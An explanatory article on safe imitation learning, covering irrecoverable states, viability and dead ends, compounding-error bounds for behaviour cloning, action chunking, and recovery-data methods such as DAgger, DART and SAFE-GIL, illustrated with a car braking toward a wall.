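# Safe imitation learning: irrecoverable states and safety in models that generate trajectories

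## What is an irrecoverable state?

An irrecoverable state is one in which an accident has not happened yet but no later action can prevent it. In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and other machines whose work is easier to demonstrate than to write down as rules. The system never copies the behaviour exactly. Many of its errors are harmless, such as setting a cup down a centimetre to the left, but some lead to an irrecoverable state. Safe imitation learning is the study of how to copy behaviour while keeping the learner out of these states.

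For a car approaching a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. An action is a setting of the brake or accelerator, and a policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, here from a good driver who stops short of the wall. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrated action in each state. The training usually penalises only the difference between the predicted and recorded braking, so an error of a given size counts the same 200 m from the wall as it does 30 m from it.

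Running the trained policy, on the road or in a simulator, produces a trajectory called a rollout. To judge a rollout, engineers often assign each step a safety cost, a number that measures harm and is separate from the reward for doing the task. For example, the safety cost could be 1 at the step where the car hits the wall and 0 at every other step.

### Unsafe and irrecoverable states

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400/16 = 25 m. At 20 m from the wall, the car has hit nothing and its safety cost so far is zero, but even with full braking it will hit the wall 1.4 s later at about 9 m/s. Gentler braking would make the impact harder. At 30 m from the wall, the car can still stop with 5 m left.

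*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines this difference formally. It assumes a deterministic world, in which a function T gives the next state for each state and action, and it relies on the engineer to list the states that count as failures, S_unsafe. A state s is irrecoverable if it is not in S_unsafe but every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, starting from s and following T, leads into S_unsafe at some step. A state is therefore recoverable if at least one sequence of actions avoids failure forever, whether or not the learner would find it.

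Thomas and colleagues use "unsafe" for both failures and irrecoverable states. It is clearer to use the word only for failures, such as a collision. "Safe" is also ambiguous. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that some authors call a state safe only if failure can still be avoided from it, while others, themselves included, use the word for any state that is not yet a failure. Under the second definition, a robot that can no longer avoid falling is in a safe state until it hits the floor.

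Engineers can usually list the failures but seldom the irrecoverable states, because identifying those takes knowledge of the dynamics. If the car's brakes manage only 5 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 25 m to 40 m, even though the wall hasn't moved. With the original brakes and double the speed, the boundary moves to 100 m. A textbook treatment of motion planning, *The region of inevitable collision*, likewise shows that the region grows with the square of the speed. The idea also applies beyond vehicles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Spilled sweets are easy to recognise in a camera image. But if the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too fast, the spill is already certain while the sweets are still inside, and neither slowing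 down nor tilting the bag will prevent it.

Thomas and colleagues trace their definitions to a 2008 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In that paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted to let a learner experiment on industrial plant without breaking it. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy starting there could guarantee that a fatal transition would never occur. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. For the car at 20 m/s, the stretch between 25 and 27 m is critical if the policy acts every tenth of a second, because a single step without braking covers 2 m and leaves too little room to stop.

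The test case was a simplified gas turbine, with a fuel level that the controller can change by 0.05 per step and a vibration called humming. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel stays above 0.5. Many states of this turbine have a high reward but are irrecoverable. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, more than two and a half times what the optimal policy earns on average, so a learner that judged states by their current reward would steer toward this state. Calculating forward from the turbine's equations shows that even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches 8.9 by the sixth step and the reward falls to about −1.65, below the fatal threshold of −1. Cutting the fuel more slowly makes the humming worse.

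### How long before the failure arrives

The definition does not limit how many steps can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and reaching an unsafe one. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that there is a fixed number, H*, such that from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of H* actions reaches an unsafe state.

For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, H* is 25 steps of 0.1 s. Full braking delays the impact longest, and the delay is greatest when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is only just inside its stopping distance, so that it touches the wall at almost no speed. This delay approaches 20/8, or 2.5 s. If the car can reach 40 m/s, the delay is 5 s and H* is 50. The horizon therefore grows in proportion to the car's top speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of that speed.

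The assumption makes it possible to test whether a state is recoverable without examining the infinite future. If a planner with an accurate model finds one sequence of 25 actions without a crash, the state is recoverable. Thomas and colleagues also use H* to calculate how large the penalty for failure must be for the best policy to always avoid it. In their experiments on simulated robots that run and hop, they did not know the true H*. They tried 5 and 10 steps of lookahead, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used 10.

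Whether a fixed H* exists depends on the domain. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) built a small navigation task in which an agent that has entered the doomed region can wander for a random number of steps before it reaches the "death gate". If the wandering has no cap, no fixed H* is sufficient. They then applied the idea to hospital records of patients with sepsis and estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. These estimates come from neural networks trained on past records, and no one could test them by giving the same patients a different treatment. Still, they suggest that the time between losing the last chance of recovery and seeing the result can be far longer than in a braking problem.

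### Every controller, or only this one

The car in the earlier example, 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, is in a recoverable state because full braking stops it in 25 m. A policy that has learned to brake at only 5 m/s² needs 40 m, so if nothing intervenes, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. The car therefore has two safe sets. At this speed, the safe set begins 25 m from the wall for the best available controller and 40 m from it for the imitator.

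After the imitator has braked gently for about 0.7 s, the car is at a distance of roughly 17 m with a speed of 16 m/s, and the state becomes irrecoverable because even full braking fails. Until then, a better controller could take over. The larger set can therefore be used to check whether a rescue is possible, and the smaller one to check whether the policy needs rescuing. If someone treats 25 m as the limit of safety but leaves the braking to the weak policy, the car will crash from a recoverable state.

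Mistaking recoverable states for irrecoverable ones also does harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) describes a beginner who runs off the road several times on narrow lanes and concludes that narrow lanes are inherently dangerous. A network trained to predict future safety cost can make the same mistake. If it predicts the cost under a clumsy policy, it marks as unsafe many states that a skilled driver could handle, and the learner never explores them. The paper's method instead predicts the cost under a separate recovery policy whose only aim is safety. If that policy were optimal, the states it could not recover from would be exactly the irrecoverable ones. A recovery policy learned from limited data gives only an approximate boundary, which will tend to be too cautious as long as the predictions are sound.

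### Irreversible changes

A state is irrecoverable only if it leads to a failure on the engineer's list. Many irreversible changes do not meet this condition. A cook who slices an onion cannot put it back together, but the cook meant to slice it, and a sliced onion is not a listed failure. Forbidding a robot to make any irreversible change would prevent it from doing useful tasks such as making soup.

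A system can be stuck without being in an irrecoverable state. *The region of inevitable collision* considers a car that has driven into a blind alley and cannot reverse. The car will eventually collide if it keeps driving, but it can stop and stay where it is, so its state is outside the region. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) separates the states from which a system can avoid failure forever from those from which it can reach a target. A robot whose path is blocked can no longer reach its target, but it can still stay unharmed. If the engineer counts being stranded in an alley as a failure, however, then a stranded robot's state is irrecoverable, because the definition takes the list of failures as given, even if the list is bad.

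### Cost budgets

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead aims to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total harm stays under a set limit, a formulation called a constrained Markov decision process. Such a limit suits harms that add up in small amounts, such as wear on a gearbox, but it is a poor way to express a requirement like "never hit the wall".

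One reason is that the budget applies to an average over runs. Zhang and colleagues observe that if a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and later costs count as much as early ones, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. A budget of 0.02 therefore allows a crash in two runs out of a hundred.

Combining large and small harms in one total makes the problem worse. Suppose a crash costs 100, a wheel over the painted line costs 1, and the budget is an average of 1 per run. A policy that drives 99 runs without error and destroys the car in the 100th averages 1 and meets the budget, while a policy that never crashes but touches the line twice in every run averages 2 and fails. In the run that ends in the crash, the running total is still 0 when the car is 20 m from the wall, because the cost is added only at the collision, after the last decision that could have prevented it.

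Setting the budget to zero closes the gap in principle, because a safety cost is never negative and an expected total of zero therefore rules out violations. Wang and Zhang (2026) do this in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But a zero expected cost is hard to verify by testing, since a hundred runs without a crash are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of about 3%. Wang and Zhang object that limits on cumulative cost do not directly guarantee safety throughout a trajectory, yet their main benchmark result is that their method meets the average cost limit on all 17 tasks. Average cost is the usual measure in the field, but it does not show how bad the worst run was.

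### Viability kernels and dead ends

In control theory, the states that are neither failures nor irrecoverable form the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a controller needs the kernel because a rule that only forbids entering a failure state at the next step may become impossible to obey. Wang and Zhang find the kernel by starting with every non-failure state, dropping those from which no action leads back into the set, and repeating. For the car at 20 m/s, ten rounds exclude distances under 16 m and twenty exclude those under 24 m. The boundary settles at 25 m after 25 rounds, because H* is 25.

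In reinforcement learning, the common term is dead end, which Fatemi and colleagues define as a state from which the bad outcome follows with probability one, whatever anyone does. Dead ends, supercritical states and irrecoverable states are the same in a deterministic world, but they can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose the road has a one in ten chance of being wet, which would limit braking to 5 m/s². At 20 m/s with 30 m left to stop, even the best driver crashes one time in ten. This state is supercritical under Hans and colleagues' definition because no policy can guarantee safety, but it is not a dead end because the car stops nine times in ten. Thomas and colleagues outline a graded definition, in which a state is p-irrecoverable if even the best policy fails with probability at least p, but they left experiments with it to later work.

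Eisele and colleagues fix a tolerance δ and a finite number of steps, and count a state as viable if some policy stays safe for that many steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They describe the remaining states as ones where failure is unavoidable "with high probability", but their formula also excludes states where failure is unlikely. With δ at 0.05, the wet-road state is not viable, although its chance of failure is only 10%.

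A definition that tolerates some probability of failure resembles a cost budget, but the two apply their limits differently. A viability condition requires the lowest achievable risk to stay below δ at each state the car enters. A cost budget limits the average cost over all runs, so a policy can satisfy it while steering two cars in every hundred into a state where a crash is certain.

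## Why do imitators drift into states they cannot leave?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states that the demonstrator visited. When the policy runs, its own actions determine which states it reaches, so a small error can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited.

Suppose the demonstrator always begins to brake 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s and slows by 4 m/s², which stops the car 10 m short. At the 30 m mark, this driver is travelling at 12.6 m/s. An imitator that brakes at 3.6 m/s² passes the same mark at 13.6 m/s. The car can still stop easily, but no demonstration contains this combination of distance and speed, so the network has to extrapolate and its next error may be larger. That error takes the car further from the recorded states, where the network has even less relevant training data. Researchers call the gap between the demonstrated states and those the policy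 visits covariate shift, and the growth of small errors into large ones compounding error.

The shift is worst when a policy's actions feed directly into its next input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its own previous action as an input. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later. In a recording of 100 steps with one switch from accelerator to brake, a policy that repeats the last action is right about 99% of the time. On the road, if this policy brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input and the car keeps braking.

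Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to limited data or a limited model, whose errors accumulate in the states that the learner's own mistakes produce. Earlier researchers thought the learner was mistaking a correlation for a cause. Spencer and colleagues disagree because the learner in the experiments they examined could observe every relevant variable, and would have learned the right rule with unlimited data from every state.

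### How the cost grows with the length of the task

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bounds on this process. Spencer and colleagues state them for a task that lasts T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. For behaviour cloning, ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

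The T²ε bound has a short derivation if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the expert, so the probability that it ever makes a mistake is at most Tε. After the mistake, it may be in a state for which it has no data, and in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 on each of up to T remaining steps. Multiplying this maximum cost of T by the probability Tε gives T²ε.

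The second bound applies when the expert also labels the states that the learner visits, as in the data-collection procedure DAgger. If ε is the error rate on those states, the excess cost is at most uTε, where u is an upper bound on the extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, if a car drifts over a lane marking and a good driver needs three steps to bring it back, each with a cost of 1, then u is 3 and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task.

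If the wrong action leads to an irrecoverable state, the expert cannot recover by taking over. Suppose the mistake comes at the first step and every step from then on has a cost of 1. The extra cost is T, so u is T and the bound uTε becomes T²ε, the same as for behaviour cloning. Even if the expert labels the state 20 m from the wall with "full braking" and the learner copies that label perfectly, the car will still crash. Labels from states just outside the boundary can still make a crossing less likely, but the bound does not reflect this because u depends only on the worst single action.

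Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, and the error adds a loss of 1 at that step and every later one. The probability that an error has occurred by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected loss is the sum of these probabilities over all steps. This is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If each error added a loss of 1 only at the step where it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

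The quadratic growth does not continue forever. Over 1,000 steps the expected cost is about 368, while T²ε is 1,000, which is uninformative as a bound because the cost could not exceed 1,000 anyway. The growth also depends on how cost is counted. If a crash adds 1 once and ends the run, instead of adding 1 for every step after the crash, the same error rate gives an expected cost of only 0.095 over 100 steps and 0.181 over 200.

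### Where the demonstrator has been

Engineers often find that behaviour cloning works well despite the T²ε bound. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes, which they illustrate with a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the learner's class of policies includes the expert's own policy (realisability), so enough data can drive ε to zero, leaving no error to compound. In the hard regime, the class does not include the expert's policy, so some error always remains, and the learner reaches some states that the expert never visits. An excess cost of order T²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can be consulted again. In the Goldilocks regime, which lies between these two, the learner still cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, if only rarely. Spencer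 and colleagues express this as a limit C on the density ratio, which is how often the learner visits a state divided by how often the expert does. Behaviour cloning then has an excess cost of at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller.

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a method for the Goldilocks regime that needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. It runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the density ratio for each demonstrated state, and retrains the policy with each example's error multiplied by that ratio. It then repeats the process, because the new policy visits different states. If the learner spends 10% of its time near the edge of the road and the expert spends 1%, the error on each recorded example from there is multiplied by ten. A policy that cannot fit every state well therefore makes its remaining errors in states it rarely visits.

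The excess cost of the simplest form of ALICE is at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the reweighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratio. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, the upper bound is 0.5 for behaviour cloning and 0.1 for ALICE, provided that ALICE's ratio is exact and its reweighted error is no larger than the original error.

Reweighting fails in states the expert never visited, because the density ratio there is infinite and there are no recorded examples to reweight. The simulator can show that the learner drives into a ditch, but not what the expert would do there. This problem matters most for irrecoverable states. The condition on the density ratio requires the expert to sometimes enter every state that the learner enters. If those include irrecoverable states, the expert must sometimes crash, so demonstrations from a careful driver do not meet the condition.

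Spencer and colleagues also construct three small decision processes to distinguish between the expert's ability to recover and the learner's. In each, the expert never leaves the course, and the penalty per step is 0 on the course and 1 in every other state.

- When one correct action leads back to the course, u is 1. Behaviour cloning can still reach T²ε, because the expert never strays and so never demonstrates the correct action. A variant that compares the states resulting from the learner's actions with those the expert visited achieves a cost of order Tε.
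- When the way back takes k steps, that comparison no longer helps, because no single action brings the learner back among the expert's states. Behaviour cloning and ALICE can both reach T²ε, while DAgger achieves a cost of order kTε.
- When no way back exists, every method can reach T²ε.

An imitator can therefore be stuck in a state that any competent driver could leave. The state is irrecoverable in the strict sense only in the third process, but the learner can perform equally badly in all three.

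The evidence for ALICE is theoretical. Spencer and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on common simulated control benchmarks and found that it left too little room for improvement to compare methods. With 25 demonstrations, the cloned policy scored 5,349 on a walking robot, close to the expert's 5,496. It did less well on a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against the expert's 4,186. They concluded that most of these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and do not reproduce the compounding errors that engineers see in practice.

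### Discrete actions and longer demonstrations

The bounds above hold ε fixed as the task gets longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead holds the number of demonstrations fixed. Demonstrations of longer tasks contain more recorded actions, so the learner may make fewer errors per step.

Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner chooses among a finite number N of policies that includes the expert's, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward after n demonstrations is at most 8R·log(2N/δ)/n below the expert's. The length of the task does not appear in this formula.

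If a run is scored only by whether it ends in a crash, R is 1. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 140/n, so 14,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee that the learner crashes at most one percentage point more often than the expert, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. Neural networks do not form a finite list of a million policies, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

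The proof works with whole runs rather than single steps. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Training on the expert's runs can therefore limit how often they disagree on the learner's runs. The learner loses nothing on a run without a disagreement and at most R on a run with one, even if the disagreement leads straight into an irrecoverable state.

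This is compatible with the T²ε bound. In the numerical case above, suppose the demonstrations become twice as long, their number stays the same, and errors remain evenly spread over the steps. The error rate per step then falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the expected cost over 200 steps is 9.7 instead of the 18.8 it would be at 0.1%. The expected cost doubles when the task length doubles because R, the largest possible total cost, also doubles.

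The result requires the expert's policy to be in the learner's class, so it applies to Spencer and colleagues' easy regime and doesn't resolve the difficulty of the hard one. It also requires the learner to use the same network at every step. If a separate policy is trained for each step, longer demonstrations don't give any of them more data, and the quadratic growth can return. If the expert is noisy and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length.

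Foster and colleagues prove that, under the favourable conditions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve the worst-case bound in general, even in a problem where one wrong action lowers the total reward by only 1. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert, measured on a fixed reward scale, did not widen as the task grew longer. They caution that their theory may not account for practical problems such as a policy class that does not contain the expert.

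### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A brake pedal has a continuous range of positions, and a learner almost never reproduces a recorded one exactly. If every difference counts as an error, ε is 1 and the bounds do not rule out a mistake at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show this for functions of one variable whose slope never exceeds 1. From n noiseless samples, a learner can predict such a function to within an error of about 1/n, but its expected rate of inexact predictions is 100%. They point out that the results of both Ross and Foster rely on a kind of accuracy that is unattainable here.

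With continuous actions, the size of an error matters, and so does whether the system then amplifies or dampens it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially not only in systems that are hard to control, such as a broom balanced on a hand, but also in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself.

A learner can destabilise a stable system. Suppose a trolley rolls along a line and, if left alone, loses 10% of any sideways deviation at each step. All the demonstrations run exactly along the line, so they contain no information about how to react to a deviation. If the learned policy happens to push the trolley further from the line by 20% of the current deviation at each step, the deviation is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 each time. A deviation of 1 mm grows to about 117 mm after 50 steps, even though the policy makes no error on the demonstrated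 states.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. The learner does not have enough data to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to match the demonstrations, and any policy that does match them lets small errors grow in one of the two worlds.

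The theorem covers every learner that returns a "simple" policy, one that is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no random noise or noise with the same distribution in every state. For each such learner, the family contains a problem on which the error during execution is, up to a cap, at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error attainable on the demonstrations. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 when T is 100 steps and 17,000 when T is 200. More data helps little, because if errors grow by 5% per step, a first error ten times smaller reaches a given size only 47 steps later.

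Rounding the actions to a discrete set does not restore Foster and colleagues' guarantee. The learner could then match the rounded actions exactly, but rounding introduces a small error at each step, which the system can amplify exponentially.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult systems. Errors compounded badly under ordinary behaviour cloning. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better. Yet a controller that did nothing and one that issued random commands both ended up with smaller errors than all the learned policies. Their errors were larger at first, but neither controller responded to its own deviations, so the system's natural stability kept the errors from accumulating.

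This is a worst-case result about specially constructed problems, so it does not show that a typical robot task behaves this way. The theorem also no longer holds if the learner knows the dynamics, because the learner can then rule out policies that would destabilise the system. If the system may itself be unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some problems, every algorithm fails if it learns only from the expert's demonstrations. Behaviour cloning can avoid this if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which depends on how engineers collect the data.

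### Acting without looking

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and execute several of them before taking a new observation. This prevents the robot from reacting wrongly to its own errors, although it also makes the robot ignore new information during those actions. Because a chunked policy does not depend on the current state alone, the exponential lower bound for simple policies does not apply to it.

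*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that action chunking limits the imitator's error under certain conditions. The main condition is that the system is stable in open loop, meaning that if two runs start in different states and receive the same actions, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. The learner must also plan its chunks with a policy and a model of the dynamics that are stable together, though the model need not be accurate. If the robot executes long enough chunks, the error along the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

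The trolley shows why a wrong model can be good enough. Suppose the learner's model predicts that the trolley loses 30% of its deviation per step when left alone. The learner's wrong reaction adds back 20%, so the predicted deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and the planned reactions shrink with it. The real trolley loses only 10% when left alone. If the learner observes the trolley at every step, the deviation grows by 10% each time and is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. If it instead executes a 20-step plan made from the first observation, the shrinking reactions let the deviation fall to 66% of its original size. A 10-step plan leaves the deviation 12% larger. In this example, the plan has to last at least 13 steps for the deviation to shrink from one observation to the next.

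Predicting a long sequence of actions is not enough if the robot executes only the first action before predicting again. On a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of the predicted sequence raised the success rate sharply, while predicting a longer sequence had a limited effect.

The stability condition is plausible for a robot arm that receives target positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm toward each target. It does not hold for the car approaching the wall. If the car brakes too gently for a moment and then follows the expert's commands again, it is still moving too fast and is too far forward. Driving for half a second at 20 m/s without new observations also takes the car 10 m closer to the wall.

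Zhang and colleagues compare stability to recoverability in the discrete theory. In a system that satisfies the stability condition, the effects of mistakes fade, and a learner that has strayed can return to the expert's path by playing the expert's actions. It may hit something on the way, but the dynamics never make the return impossible. The theorem therefore offers little for irrecoverable states, because it excludes systems in which a single mistake can't be undone.

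### Do real policies meet the condition?

Two papers from 2026 question whether stability explains why chunking works in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) compares chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that used the current observation at every step succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. The old observation helps partly because the robot had accumulated less error at that earlier point in the run.

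Acting on an older image also lets a policy tell when a pause should end, a problem unrelated to stability. People often pause before changing direction, for instance to check that the gripper has hold of a drawer handle. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell when to move again.

Delay does not explain all of chunking's benefit. In a tool-hanging task, chunked policies succeeded 75% of the time and delayed ones 52%. Success rose to 72% when the researchers drew the delay at random at each step, so that the robot used all the time lags that a chunked policy learns. They conclude that chunking also works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel out.

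Lazzati and colleagues also derive a bound for systems in which deviations may not shrink on their own. In the worst case, a policy that reacts at every step can double its deviation each time, for a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps. If it reacts only once every k steps, each of the k blind actions can add the original deviation again. This multiplies the deviation by up to k + 1 per chunk, or (k + 1) to the power T/k overall. A delayed policy has the same upper bound. For 100 steps and chunks of 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues obtain a constant factor only because they assume that deviations fade.

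In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested that assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, he added a small error to one action, about as large as the errors a trained policy makes, and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. In most states the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay. At the median growth rate in the demonstrations, a deviation grows by about 24% over 24 steps in a task that involves picking up a can, and by about 50% in a task called Square.

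Goyal then let the policy observe the scene and choose again after each disturbed action, but this rarely made growing errors clearly shrink. The study is a single-author preprint confined to simulation, and its measurements depend on the time window, because errors tend to grow fastest just after the disturbance. It still gives little reason to expect that an imitator's errors will fade by themselves or that the imitator will correct them when it observes the scene again. Goyal concludes that engineers should explicitly train policies on the deviations they will have to recover from.

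## How can a policy be taught to recover?

An imitator can copy a recovery only if the demonstrations contain one, and careful experts rarely need to recover. The driver who always starts to brake 60 m from the wall never shows what to do 30 m from it at full speed, and a thousand more recordings of this driver would not show it either.

This problem arose in one of the first applications of imitation learning, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), a small network that steered a van from camera images. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built it in the late 1980s. A competent driver keeps the van near the middle of its lane, so the recordings rarely show the view from the edge or the steering that leads back. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the recorded images so that the van appeared to be off to one side, and calculated the steering that would bring it back.

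This works because the right steering angle can be calculated from geometry. No such formula exists for a robot that has just tipped over a cup, so many later methods put the expert into difficult states and record what the expert does.

### Running the learner or disturbing the expert

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, finds difficult states by running the learner's own policy. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They run it, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They then add these labeled states to the earlier data, retrain the policy, and repeat. In the earlier example, the imitator that braked too gently passed the 30 m mark at 13.6 m/s. An expert who wants to stop 10 m short of the wall would label this state with a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², which gives the next policy a training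 example of how to brake from there.

DAgger has a better error bound than behaviour cloning when a competent driver can recover from any single mistake with little added loss. However, the method has practical drawbacks. The expert must be available in every round and judge how hard to brake without feeling the car respond. A partly trained policy also controls the car while collecting the states for the expert to label.

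*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) leaves the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's commands. The car carries out the noisy command, but the dataset stores the expert's original command. If the noise briefly weakens the braking, the expert notices the extra speed and brakes harder, so the recording contains a recovery. DART fits the noise to the learned policy's errors, so it alternates between training and data collection.

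Random noise rarely takes the car far off course, because successive disturbances partly cancel. Suppose the noise changes the deceleration by a random amount between −1 and +1 m/s² every tenth of a second. If the expert does not react, the speed after 3 seconds is typically off by about 0.3 m/s. A disturbance that weakened the braking by 1 m/s² at every step would leave the car 3 m/s too fast in the same time. An imitator's errors can easily persist in this way, since a network that brakes too gently in one state will probably do so in the next.

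### Pushing the expert toward danger

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) chooses each disturbance to push the system toward failure. It finds the direction by reachability analysis, which computes the states that can, or must, lead to a given set of states. The engineer supplies an approximate model of the dynamics and a function l(x) that is zero or negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

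The value V(x) of a state is the smallest l that the system reaches from it when the controller keeps l as large as it can and a disturbance of limited size makes l as small as it can. If V(x) is zero or less, the worst disturbance can cause a failure whatever the controller does. These states include all the irrecoverable ones, which lead to failure even without a disturbance, and some recoverable ones. For the car at 20 m/s with brakes of 8 m/s², a disturbance of up to 2 m/s² leaves only 6 m/s² of reliable braking, so the boundary moves from 25 m to 33 m.

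The gradient of V shows how each part of the state affects safety. SAFE-GIL selects the disturbance that makes V fall fastest:

d*(x) = argmin over d of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d),

where f gives the rate of change of the state under command u and disturbance d. For the car, extra speed lowers V and the disturbance acts only through the brakes, so d* weakens them by the full permitted amount. For a robot passing a pillar on its right, d* turns the robot to the right.

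At each step of a demonstration, the software draws a disturbance limit at random between zero and a chosen maximum, computes d* for that limit, and adds d* to the expert's command. The dataset again stores the expert's own command. Ciftci and colleagues then train a policy on the dataset by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The first test of SAFE-GIL used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with a planning algorithm as the expert. Each trained policy was run from 100 random starting points. SAFE-GIL's policies collided much less often than plain behaviour cloning, especially when there were few demonstrations, while Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not improve safety. Stronger disturbances led to fewer collisions. SAFE-GIL's policies collided in 19% of runs when the maximum disturbance was 20% of the robot's turning limit, 11% when it was 40%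 and 7% when it was 60%. The robot's routes became slightly worse, as the measure that the expert minimises rose by 6% on runs without a collision. Combining SAFE-GIL with DAgger gave fewer collisions than DAgger alone and better routes than SAFE-GIL alone.

In the second test, an aircraft in a flight simulator had to roll 200 m along a runway without straying 10 m from the centreline. The expert knew the aircraft's exact position, but the imitator received only images from a camera on the wing. Policies trained with maximum disturbances of 10%, 30% and 50% of the steering limit left the runway in 66%, 63% and 11% of runs, respectively. Ciftci and colleagues say that 20–30% gave the best balance between safety and performance in their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% failure rate of the policy trained at 30%.

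The third test used a real quadrotor, a small drone that a person flew between cylinders with a game controller. Ciftci and colleagues ran each policy five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which were not in the training data. Behaviour cloning collided in 11 of its 20 runs and SAFE-GIL in none. With only 20 runs, SAFE-GIL's true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

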